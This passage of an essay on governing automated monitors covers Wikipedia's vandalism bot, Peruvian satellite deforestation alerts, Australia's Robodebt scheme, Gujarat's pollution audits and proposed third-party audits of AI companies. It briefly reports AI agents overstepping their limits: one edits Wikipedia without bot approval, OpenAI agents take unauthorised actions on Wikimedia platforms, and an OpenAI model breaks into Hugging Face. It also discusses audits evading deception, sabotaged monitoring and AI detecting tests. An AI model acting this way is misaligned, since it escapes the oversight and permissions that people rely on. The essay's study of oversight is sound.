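Penalties for vandals start small and rise, as Ostrom would have predicted. Standard warnings run from level 1 to level 4. O'Reilly's *Issuing Warnings*, part of an older manual for editors, advises choosing a level by checking the user's talk page for earlier warnings and then the page's history, because editors may delete warnings they have read. If the vandalism continues after level 4, an administrator will usually block the account. Wikipedia's *Administrators' guide/Blocking* gives 31 hours as the standard length. Repeat offenders get longer blocks, and an account used only for vandalism can be blocked indefinitely without warning.

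ClueBot NG can issue warnings, but a person decides whether to block a user. As of April 2024, Wikipedia's blocking policy never requires administrators to act on a report. Those who do must know the circumstances, give the user a clear reason and rely on evidence that others can review. The user can appeal. Confidential evidence, such as private data about who controls an account, goes to a small group of trusted editors who review one another's decisions. The community has rejected letting administrators act alone on evidence that nobody else can check.

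A mistaken warning can do harm before any person looks at it. The bot's score for an edit depends partly on the editor's earlier warnings, and in 2010 an operator thought such a warning had contributed to a false positive. One error can therefore make another more likely. An administrator who finds three warnings on a talk page may read them as three separate pieces of evidence.

ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's main vandalism detector, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. Without the bot, reverting bad edits took almost twice as long overall. People and other tools left more of them in place at first but eventually dealt with them. The community could therefore tolerate losing the bot at that time, so it could credibly threaten to switch it off. It is harder to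 say whether this is still true, because volunteers may be out of practice after relying on the bot for another 15 years.

### Text that an AI may have written

Since 2025, Wikipedia's editors have also had to deal with accusations that an AI wrote a passage, which nobody can confirm by looking at the text. In August 2025 they adopted a faster way to delete articles that appeared to come from a language model. In March 2026 they replaced a guideline that covered only new articles written from scratch with one that also bans generated content in existing articles, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own wording, or to help translate articles from a language they know.

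The editors adopted the guideline by 40 votes to 2, according to *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026), a Greek news report from ΤΑ ΝΕΑ. The guideline tells reviewers not to punish people whose style merely resembles AI writing, and to check whether the text follows the content rules. *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, by Wiki Education, which supports students who edit Wikipedia, describes a similar approach to a commercial AI detector called Pangram. The organisation found that text flagged by Pangram very often cites sources that don't contain the claim, so a flag is a reason to check the source. Any patient reader can verify that a source doesn't support a claim, whereas nobody can verify an accusation of AI use. AI-written text with accurate citations will pass this check, but it also does less damage.

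The rule on bot approval was tested in the same month. An AI agent with the username TomWikiAssist had been writing articles on subjects such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that volunteers flagged one article around 6 March and questioned the account. An administrator then blocked it for editing without approval. This was an easy case because the agent's user page disclosed that it used AI. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, seven months later, the Wikimedia Foundation said OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions on its platforms, including edits to wikis. An approval system only controls operators who apply, so editors have to find the others themselves.

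### Satellite alerts and village patrols

The machine in the Peruvian programme had even less power than ClueBot NG, because it could only send a map. Settlers, loggers and coca growers clear forest on indigenous land in Loreto, in north-eastern Peru, often under private deals with a few local families. An average community in the programme had 486 people and about 6,500 hectares, far too much land to watch on foot. Peru's Geobosques platform issues alerts when satellite images show lost tree cover, but such alerts rarely reached residents in time for them to act.

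Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested what happened when communities did receive the alerts. They worked with indigenous federations and the charity Rainforest Foundation US. The organisers drew lots in front of the federations' leaders to assign 39 of 76 communities to the programme and the other 37 to a control group. Each participating community chose three monitors, who received training, a smartphone mapping app and monthly alerts.

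The monitors earned a payment for patrolling once a month, however many reports they filed and whatever happened to the forest. This avoided the problem in Castellón, where giving accusers a share of the fine rewarded false accusations. WRI's *Global Forest Watch Helps Indigenous Peoples Reduce Deforestation* describes how the monitors walked to the places on the map, recorded what they found and took it to a community assembly. The community then decided whether to confront the intruders itself or call in the state.

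Three of the 39 communities never took part. One was heavily involved in logging and had no interest, and illegal activity near the other two made them too dangerous for staff to reach. Slough and colleagues kept all three in their main analysis because dropping them would have removed difficult cases from only one side of the comparison.

| | Forest loss avoided per community | 95% confidence interval |
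| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 8.4 hectares | 19.4 avoided to 2.6 extra lost |
| Second year | 3.3 hectares | 13.6 avoided to 7.0 extra lost |

The first-year figure is a 52 per cent reduction compared with the control group, and WRI puts the second-year reduction at 21 per cent. Both intervals include zero, so the Peruvian results alone don't establish that the programme worked. The first-year reduction was concentrated in the half of the communities at higher risk, which lost an estimated 22 hectares less than similar communities in the control group. Researchers ran coordinated trials of community monitoring at five other sites, and the pooled results show a clear reduction in resource use, though the average effect was smaller than the estimate for Peru.

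The drop in the second year probably doesn't mean that the monitors grew lax. During the first year, their monthly reports of deforestation doubled although they walked no further, apparently because they were learning where to look. Slough and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the control group had caught up. In the second year, the Peruvian state ran a campaign against coca growing in one river basin, and clearing fell in the control communities that had been losing the most forest. Chance could also account for the difference between the two years.

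The trial can't show how much the satellites contributed, because the monitors received alerts, training and pay together. Paid patrols might have achieved much the same without alerts. The patrols noticed things the satellites could not detect, since the system measures tree cover in squares of 30 by 30 metres and some clearings are smaller than that.

The programme also changed who looked after the forest. Residents were more likely than those in the control group to name the monitors as the authority responsible for it, by 22.5 percentage points. They were less willing to pay for community patrols, and fewer of them relied on assemblies or joint patrols for news of the forest, though they attended assemblies as often as before. Slough and colleagues regard the change as a possible solution to an old problem, because everyone had been tempted to leave unpaid patrols to someone else. But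 if fewer residents inspect the forest themselves, fewer can contradict a monitor who is wrong.

### When looking is not enough

Wikipedia's editors and the Peruvian communities can govern detectors they don't understand because they can check each accusation by looking, undo most errors, and refuse to act on the detectors' reports. It also helps that a community can choose how many false accusations to tolerate. All of this is harder when an accusation rests on expert inference.

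Suppose the irrigation district's AI reports that a household is taking canal water through a shallow well. Pumping the well lowers the groundwater, so more water seeps out of the canal to replace it. The evidence is a faint pattern in eight months of readings from all 1,000 gates. A neighbour who inspects the household's gate will find nothing wrong.

The AI might still be able to make a prediction that farmers can check. It could predict how far the canal will rise at a certain bridge if the pump stops for two days, and the farmers could stop the pump and measure. Rain might also raise the level, so they would want to repeat the test and include some wells that the AI considers harmless. The district could require a test like this before any penalty, much as Wikipedia's reviewers check a passage's sources instead of guessing who wrote it. Some accusations give the farmers nothing to measure.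 If the AI reports that five households have been coordinating to take slightly too much water, each by an amount within its meter's error, there may be no comparable test.

An error limit can be enforced without understanding each accusation, but somebody has to label the test cases. ClueBot NG's operators could get reliable labels because most people can recognise vandalism. For hidden wells the district would need hydrologists, and if they were wrong about one well in a hundred, they would make more mistakes than the AI errors they were trying to count. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI wrongly accuses fewer than 0.25 per cent of innocent households, the district would also need about 1,200 innocent cases without a single false accusation, which is more households than it has. The district would also have to assume that the AI treats test cases like any others.

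People can reverse an error only after somebody discovers it. Someone who makes a good Wikipedia edit knows that it was good, but the owner of the well may not know whether it draws on the canal. Some harm also remains after a correction. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) presents evidence that Wikipedia's automated tools for rejecting edits helped to drive newcomers away. Anyone can restore a newcomer's deleted sentence, but the newcomer may never return. Likewise, if a gate stays shut for a week in August, reopening it may not save the crops. The district could adapt ClueBot NG's daily limit by letting the AI close a gate once, for a few hours. The household would then be allowed to reopen it until a hearing. Cheats would take advantage of this, but they would leave a record that the hearing could use.

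The farmers judging the hearing could assess the AI's inference about the well no better than its forecasts of soil moisture. If the AI had been right in the last 50 cases they could check, they would probably uphold its accusation this time too. Human judgement of individual cases, which Australia's automated debt recovery largely removed, would remain in the district only as a formality.

Wikipedia's treatment of confidential evidence is only a partial model here, because its trusted editors can read a private log and judge it for themselves, and nobody in the district could do that with the AI's inference. Under a stricter rule, an accusation that no person can verify could lead to an inspection but never to a penalty. The AI would still be useful, because it would tell inspectors where to look. The households can live with the rule if theft that people can't verify is limited to a few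 wells. But if it accounts for most of the missing water, they will know from the AI's reports that others are cheating unpunished, and quasi-voluntary compliance will fall.

The households can replace the AI only if they can still run the canal without it, and the Peruvian trial suggests that people do less checking themselves once somebody else is doing it. The district could keep people in the habit of checking by turning the AI off for a week each season and sending them back to walk the canal.

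## Automated debt recovery in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. The system asserted debts against about 433,000 people by a method that the government later admitted was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, spent ten months investigating how this had happened. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. Robodebt is a large, well-documented case of a machine that both found the supposed offence and started the punishment, though welfare recipients, unlike villagers sharing a canal, had no hand in making the rules.

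### How averaging produced debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone without work gets the full payment, and the payment falls as earnings rise. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each person over some period, often the whole financial year. The department's computers compared the two records. If the amounts didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. Wherever the person had received more benefit than this average allowed, the department claimed an overpayment.

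Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing while on benefits, and her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, so it would bill her A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

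If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the same division would have produced the right answer, because A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight. Employers didn't have to be that precise. Averaging over a full year would also do no harm to people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter, his university's magazine. Since 1980, governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, the kind that averaging misrepresents.

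### The burden of proof

The department had compared these records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact figures. Officers used mismatches to decide where to look, much as the monitors in Peru used satellite alerts. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

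Many people couldn't provide the income details the department wanted. It asked about jobs from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff had deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters to push people into replying online, but the online system sometimes broke down. Other recipients logged on and confirmed their yearly income because the figure was correct, and nobody warned them that the computer would then average it across the year. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that many debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

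The department reasonably asked recipients first, since they know when they worked, but it was wrong to treat silence as an admission. People may fail to reply because they have moved house or because they have something to hide, so silence is weak evidence that they owe money. The department could also compel employers to hand over payroll records, which recipients could not do. A fairer rule would require evidence from whichever side can get it more easily, and with a machine monitor that will usually be the operator. In the irrigation district, the AI has readings from every gate, but a household can't produce a record of water it didn't take. If an accused household doesn't answer, somebody should visit before anyone fines it.

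The calculation was simple, but recipients couldn't check it because the debt notices didn't explain it. Whiteford worked out from outside the department what it might be doing and warned about it in 2017, though he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. This would have exposed Robodebt's error at once. It would help less with a monitor that can't be inspected, though a household that knows its share and its own meter reading could still redo the subtraction.

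### Three more years

By January 2017, about four months after the full launch, Australian media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. The public therefore knew that the monitor made mistakes, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates government agencies, asked whether the system was legal. Senior staff gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, along with a false account of why the old one no longer applied. He reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against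 their critics.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, if they could work out what had happened. Some won, because an average doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the rulings were easier to ignore, and each recipient had to argue the case without earlier rulings to rely on. In Valencia's water court, a farmer's neighbours can watch him win against a ditch-rider and use the same argument the following Thursday.

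Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second was Deanna Amato. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which ran her case, the department had claimed A$2,754, added a penalty, written to her old address and seized her tax refund before she knew the debt existed. The department later cut the debt to A$1.48, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, but her case continued. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government conceded. The Canberra Times reported that the court, in its order, found "no probative material" for the assumption that she had earned the same amount each fortnight.

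### Who paid for the mistake

Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on compensation. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, gave the victims another A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of them new to the victims' lawyers, which supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two victims tried to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government signed a new settlement.

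Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. The budget package that launched Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

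Taxpayers provided nearly all of this money, so it hardly penalised the people who had made the decisions. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Only the four who still worked in the public service were sanctioned, with penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

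Robodebt lacked an enforcer accountable to the people it watched, which Ostrom's fourth principle requires. The tribunal did not provide the quick, low-cost forum described in her sixth, since a win there changed one person's debt but not the practice. The sanctions were also not graduated. Everyone faced the same 10 per cent penalty, without any finding that they had done wrong, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

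### Fines when every breach is detected

A monitor that knew what people had earned in each fortnight would avoid the averaging error, and it could also use much smaller penalties. Suppose a household gains 10 by taking extra water and cares only about average gains and losses. A fine deters it if the fine exceeds 10 divided by the chance of detection, so the fine can be smaller when detection is more likely. The last column of the table covers a district that also makes offenders give back what they gained.

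| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | If the offender also returns the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

If only 1 per cent of thefts are detected, the fine on a household that is caught has to make up for 99 thefts that nobody noticed. Certain detection removes this need, so fines can be smaller and mistakes cost innocent households less. With an error limit of 0.25 per cent, which allows two or three false accusations a week, innocent households would pay a total of about 2,400 a week if fines were 1,000, and about 24 if fines were just over 10. If the monitor misses nothing, small fines could also deter people without the willing cooperation that Ostrom's cases relied on.

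False accusations also weaken deterrence, as in Ostrom's example of the two herders, because a household that may be fined anyway has less to gain from honesty. To deter cheating, the fine must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between a cheat's chance of being fined and an honest household's. If the AI catches every cheat but also fines a fifth of honest households, the minimum fine rises from 10 to 12.5. If honest households are as likely to be fined as cheats, no fine is large enough. Robodebt came close to this for people with irregular work, because honest reporting gave them little protection.

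In a sense, Robodebt was already a near-perfect detector, but only of mismatches between two records. Under the old system, officers had time to check only a small share of these, so many people with an innocent mismatch never heard about it. Automation removed this accidental protection, and every false accusation that the recipient couldn't rebut became a debt. A flaw in the rule also affected everyone in the same position, whereas 50 human guards would probably each have made different mistakes.

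One drawback of mild penalties is that few households will give up a morning to contest a fine of 11, so the AI's errors may go unreported and make its record look better than it is. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some Australians paid debts they didn't owe because they couldn't disprove them. Whenever a household wins a hearing, the district could require the AI's supplier to reopen every case decided on the same grounds and refund the fines without waiting to be asked. If the department had treated its tribunal defeats this way, Robodebt could have ended years earlier.

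### Room for leniency

Graduated sanctions also work differently under a perfect monitor. Suppose a household loses access to the canal the fourth time it is caught stealing water. If guards detect one theft in ten, the household will have stolen an average of 40 times by then and is plainly a habitual thief. An AI that detects every theft would cut it off after four, perhaps all in one bad fortnight. A district that installs the AI but keeps its old scale of penalties therefore makes them far harsher without voting to. To avoid this, it would need to add steps to the scale or let old offences lapse.

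Even with more steps, the AI would have punished almost everyone in Yamanaka in the 1930s, when sympathetic inspectors let illegal woodcutting pass. Villagers were felling trees above the permitted size and using forbidden tools, and nearly all of them knew the others were too. Yet according to the research Ostrom drew on, they tried to restrain themselves and took wood only out of desperation.

Leniency can also help a village notice a bad rule. In Hirano, another Japanese village, a guard once came upon thirty people cutting poles in the closed commons, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to hold up their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late for the crop. The village still fined them, but it took the fine as a donation to the school instead of the usual sake for the guard. When so many respectable people break a rule, the rule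 may well be a bad one. Australian ministers had similar evidence about automated debt recovery in early 2017 and responded by attacking the people who complained.

An AI will not overlook anything unless the district tells it to, and a written exemption is easy to exploit. If fines stopped whenever 30 per cent of households overdrew, households could agree to overdraw together. In Yamanaka no one had promised the woodcutters immunity, which may have helped to keep them moderate. The district could instead let the farmers who hear disputes each week suspend fines during a hardship. To stop them from favouring their relatives, it could let them suspend fines only for a whole section of the canal at once.

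They would still have to judge how much overuse the canal could withstand. If every household took a tenth more than its share in a week with no water to spare, the canal would run dry after about 909 households, and the last 90 would get nothing. Yamanaka's inspectors could look at the trees, but the farmers would have to rely on the AI's forecast of the water supply.

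## Who picks and pays the auditor, from Gujarat's factories to AI companies

The farmers could hire an expert to check the AI's forecasts, but they would then have to trust the expert. The Indian state of Gujarat has had the same problem with the auditors who check factory pollution. In 1996 its High Court ordered the more heavily polluting plants to have an independent audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimney and the waste pipe, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

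Under the rules, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, and many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and hardly reviewed them.

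### Factories that could not choose their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

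Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting them. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it.

| | Auditors, old system | Repeat readings, old system | Auditors, reformed system | Repeat readings, reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
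| Airborne particles: readings just under the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent in the reformed system. For airborne particles, old-system auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. They probably favoured figures just under the limit because a very clean report would have looked suspicious. The repeat readings did not bunch just under the limit, as they would have if the plants themselves had been aiming for it.

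About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Plants in the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so an honest report was a serious threat only to the dirtiest plants.

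The size of the reduction depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old audit system. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

The four parts of the reform were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. But in the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. So the improvement didn't come from recruiting better firms or from giving auditors more money in general.

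Of the reform's parts, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. Nobody randomized the timing, so another change at the start of that year might explain the rise. There is also a hint that repeat checks mattered by themselves. After one of an audit firm's plants was checked, the firm became more accurate at old-system plants, apparently because it realised that checks could happen there too.

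Only an argument supports random assignment and the central fund, though it is a good one. As long as plants choose their auditors, an audit firm gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checks a fifth of its work. A higher fee alone would also achieve little, since a dishonest auditor could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. The reformed fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but proper measurement cost an estimated 26,000 more, so auditors probably weren't honest just to keep a lucrative job.

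The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### AI companies and their assessors

Outside assessors of AI companies depend on the companies in much the same way. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these assessors get their money from both philanthropy and the companies, and usually work under confidential contracts that the companies have a large part in writing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a recent case in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing that METR used. This doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but Gujarat's reformers would have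 taken the money from a common fund.

A common fund would not be enough, because AI companies also control access. An assessor who publishes something damaging may not get to see the next model, even if the company has never paid them. An auditor in Gujarat could at least put a probe in a factory's chimney to measure pollution. Randomly assigned AI auditors would also need a legal right of access.

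It would also need more auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess the safety of the most advanced AI full-time. Most work for a handful of specialised organisations. One mainly tests for deception and another for help with biological weapons, so a random draw couldn't simply substitute one for the other.

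### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from trying out a product to taking apart the computers it runs on. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that the public can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
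| 1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, with safety documents, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years of full access to every model, the training data and all relevant staff and decisions | Sabotaged monitoring tools, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
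| 4 | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, inspections of chips and premises, and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended level 1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they thought both might have to wait until 2027 even with prompt investment. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

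Level 4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", good enough for rival states that expect each other to cheat. Much of it is accounting for computing power. A company with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The chips produce signed records of what they ran, and auditors store these in a form that shows any later alteration. If the records cover only 6.8 million hours, the company has to explain the other 400,000. The chips may have been idle, or they may have trained an undeclared model.

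The company might also tamper with the chips, so auditors take apart a sample. Teams that share no tools or suppliers verify the results independently. Inspectors visit at short notice, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting unrecorded computing power.

All of this guards against deception by a company. In the irrigation district, a level 4 audit could confirm that the AI at the gates is the one the auditors examined, and that the supplier has not secretly retrained it to favour a customer. But the households could not learn from the audit whether the AI had a good reason for closing a gate. If the AI is uninspectable, they could not learn this from the research into models' inner workings that begins at level 3 either.

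### What the laws require

Both the main federal bill in the United States and California's new law let AI companies hire and pay their own auditors. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives introduced the federal bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to committees on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

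The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets two levels of scrutiny based on a company's size over the previous three years. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

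A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the framework is good enough. This verifier can see unredacted records. At least every six months, it reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't tone down the report before officials see it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

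The bill's nearest equivalent to Gujarat's accuracy bonus is the threat of losing a licence. A verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the company ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers who are held accountable for results in practice will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

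The Gujarat results give some reason for doubt, because competition for clients made leniency profitable there. Repeat readings in Gujarat exposed inaccurate auditors within weeks, but the bill is concerned with disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. These should be rare, so a lenient verifier could attract clients for years before anything went wrong. Government experts could expose weak verifiers sooner by repeating a random sample of their tests. The bill does require a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

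California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for verifiers. Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, and no company has to hire one. But companies have a reason to want a favourable audit, because if someone sues over harm done by an AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

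Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires annual independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, while Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. A second California law bars unregistered auditors from auditing AI. The federal bill would override state audit rules such as Illinois's. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory federal audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

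A voluntary European Union code of practice requires companies that sign it to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

### Measuring a judgement a second time

Gujarat's reform depended on being able to repeat an auditor's pollution reading. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch couldn't show that an auditor was biased, but over many readings the random differences evened out and any bias remained. AI has no standard instrument for taking comparable readings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

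Some of the AI's work in the irrigation district is plain measurement, which an auditor can check without understanding the AI. Suppose a gauge at the head of the canal shows 1,000 units of water going in, another at the tail shows 30 flowing out, and the AI reports that the gates took 880. That leaves 90 units unaccounted for. If about 50 normally seep into the ground, somebody has probably taken the other 40. This check won't identify the thief, but it would expose an AI that was hiding large thefts, provided the AI doesn't control the two gauges.

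An auditor can compare the AI's forecasts with what happens. If the AI gives a 90 per cent chance of low water on 50 occasions, and the water is low on only 30 of them, it is exaggerating the danger. The test works best on something the AI can't influence, such as the flow of the river upstream. If the AI cuts everyone's share because it expects the canal to run dry, and the canal doesn't, the auditor can't tell from that whether the cut worked or there was never any danger.

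An auditor with a copy of the AI can also present the same case again with the households' names swapped, which would have been impossible with a Valencian syndic. If the onions get water under one name but not the other, the AI is favouring one household. This works only if the AI can't detect the test. It also shows only whether the AI is consistent, because a copy that misjudges the soil will misjudge it both times. A different AI could give a second opinion, but it might make the same mistakes.

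Decisions on which competent people disagree are the hardest to audit. An auditor can check a chimney measurement by repeating it, since two honest engineers should get roughly the same figure. But two honest syndics might differ over whether the onions or the potatoes need water first, so the auditor would have no correct answer to compare with the AI's. The households could vote on priorities in advance, such as watering fruit trees before vegetables because the trees take years to replace, and the auditor could then check whether the AI had followed those priorities.

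### Appointing auditors for people who can't assess them

The researchers appointed Gujarat's auditors on behalf of the regulator, and the people living near the factories had no say. The households in the district could draw an auditor by lot, which takes no expertise, but somebody would first have to decide which auditors were good enough to be in the draw. A government licence would help, provided the government doesn't also run the monitor. The Australian government ran its debt system itself, and its officials misled the ombudsman who was checking it.

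Brundage and colleagues also raise the possibility of using insurers, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. In the district, though, an insurer would pay only when a household made a claim. It would want auditors to find wrongful gate closures but would have little reason to care about thefts the AI had missed, since the households that lost water would not know to claim.

A federation of districts might do better, and it would fit Ostrom's eighth principle, on nested layers of organization. A $1 million audit would cost each of the district's 1,000 households $1,000. If 50 districts of the same size used the same AI and shared the audit, it would cost each household $20. The federation could employ a few specialists to decide who was qualified, draw auditors by lot, pay them from the common fund and publish how closely their findings matched the repeat checks. Farmers could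 then see whether an auditor's figures were usually wrong, even if they didn't understand soil moisture.

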